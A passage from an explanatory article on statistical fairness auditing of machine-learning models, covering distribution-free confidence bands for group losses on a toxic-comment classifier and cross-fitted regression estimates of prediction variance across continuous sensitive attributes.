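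If both intervals hold with 95 percent probability, so does the limit on the variance. The guarantee applies to any sample size and any loss distribution. Smaller samples give wider intervals and a higher limit, so a lack of data counts against the model, unlike in a significance test.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on a model that detects toxic comments, with four groups defined by race and gender. They bounded the average group loss and the largest gap between smoothed group medians. Each cell gives the result for 100 and then 200 comments per group:

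| Method | Average group loss | Largest gap between medians |
|---|---|---|
| DKW band | 0.368 / 0.322 | 0.909 / 0.970 |
| Berk–Jones band | 0.345 / 0.312 | 0.075 / 0.007 |
| Numerically optimized band | 0.327 / 0.306 | 0.016 / 0.003 |
| Value in the sample | 0.204 / 0.201 | 0.00004 / 0.0001 |

The first two bands are standard. The third uses a neural network to adjust the band to the chosen measure without reducing its coverage. This adjustment made a large difference for the medians. The limits on average loss remained loose, at 60 percent above the sample value with 100 comments per group. A limit on the variance of average losses would probably be loose too.

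The guarantee also assumes that future data come from the same distribution as the test data. If a lender starts to attract different applicants, the limit may no longer hold.

### Continuous attributes and cross-fitting

For a continuous attribute S, the auditor must estimate the average prediction m(s) by regressing the predictions on S. A flexible regression can fit noise, just as separate group averages do. For ordinary least squares with k coefficients besides the intercept, the variance of the fitted values is too large by about k·σ²/n, where σ² is the variance in the predictions that S does not explain.

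The Communities and Crime analysis had ten sensitive variables and 397 test communities. A linear regression would inflate the estimated variance by 2.5 percent of σ². Adding all squares and pairwise products would raise the number of coefficients to 65 and the inflation to 16 percent.

A rigid regression can instead miss a disparity no matter how much data the auditor has, as the straight line did in the earlier age example.

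Cross-fitting keeps the auditor from mistaking noise for real dependence on S, because chance patterns in one half of the data do not recur in the other. The auditor fits the regression h on one half, evaluates it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results.

The result depends on what the auditor calculates on the second half. The variance of h(S) is still too large, because h keeps the errors it picked up from the first half. The covariance between the new predictions and h(S) does not have this problem. If h(s) = m(s) + e(s), where e is the error of the regression, then

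Cov(g, h(S)) = V + Cov(m(S), e(S))

The last term is zero on average if the regression is right on average at every value of S. The 20 groups of 50 people, split into halves of 25 per group, show how much the choice matters:

| Calculation on the second half | Average result when V = 0 |
|---|---|
| Variance of h(S) | 0.0095 |
| Variance of the predictions minus the squared error of h | −0.010 |
| Covariance of the predictions with h(S) | 0 |

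The variance of h(S) is even further from the true value than the ordinary plug-in estimate of 0.00475, because each half contains only 25 people per group. The covariance works because, like the pairs in the CVaR test, it multiplies outcomes only from different people. Cross-fitting cannot fix a regression that is too rigid, such as a line that can't fit the disparity in either half.

Petrulionyte and colleagues used cross-fitting to measure V, which they call DPVar, for every method they compared. On the crime data, they divided the communities into five parts instead of two and fitted the neural network from three starting points. They also repeated the estimates with a different type of regression, based on decision trees. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.999 across 60 evaluations. This is strong evidence that the ranking of the models does not depend on the type of regression,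 but both regressions could still overstate or understate V by a similar proportion, which the correlation would not show.
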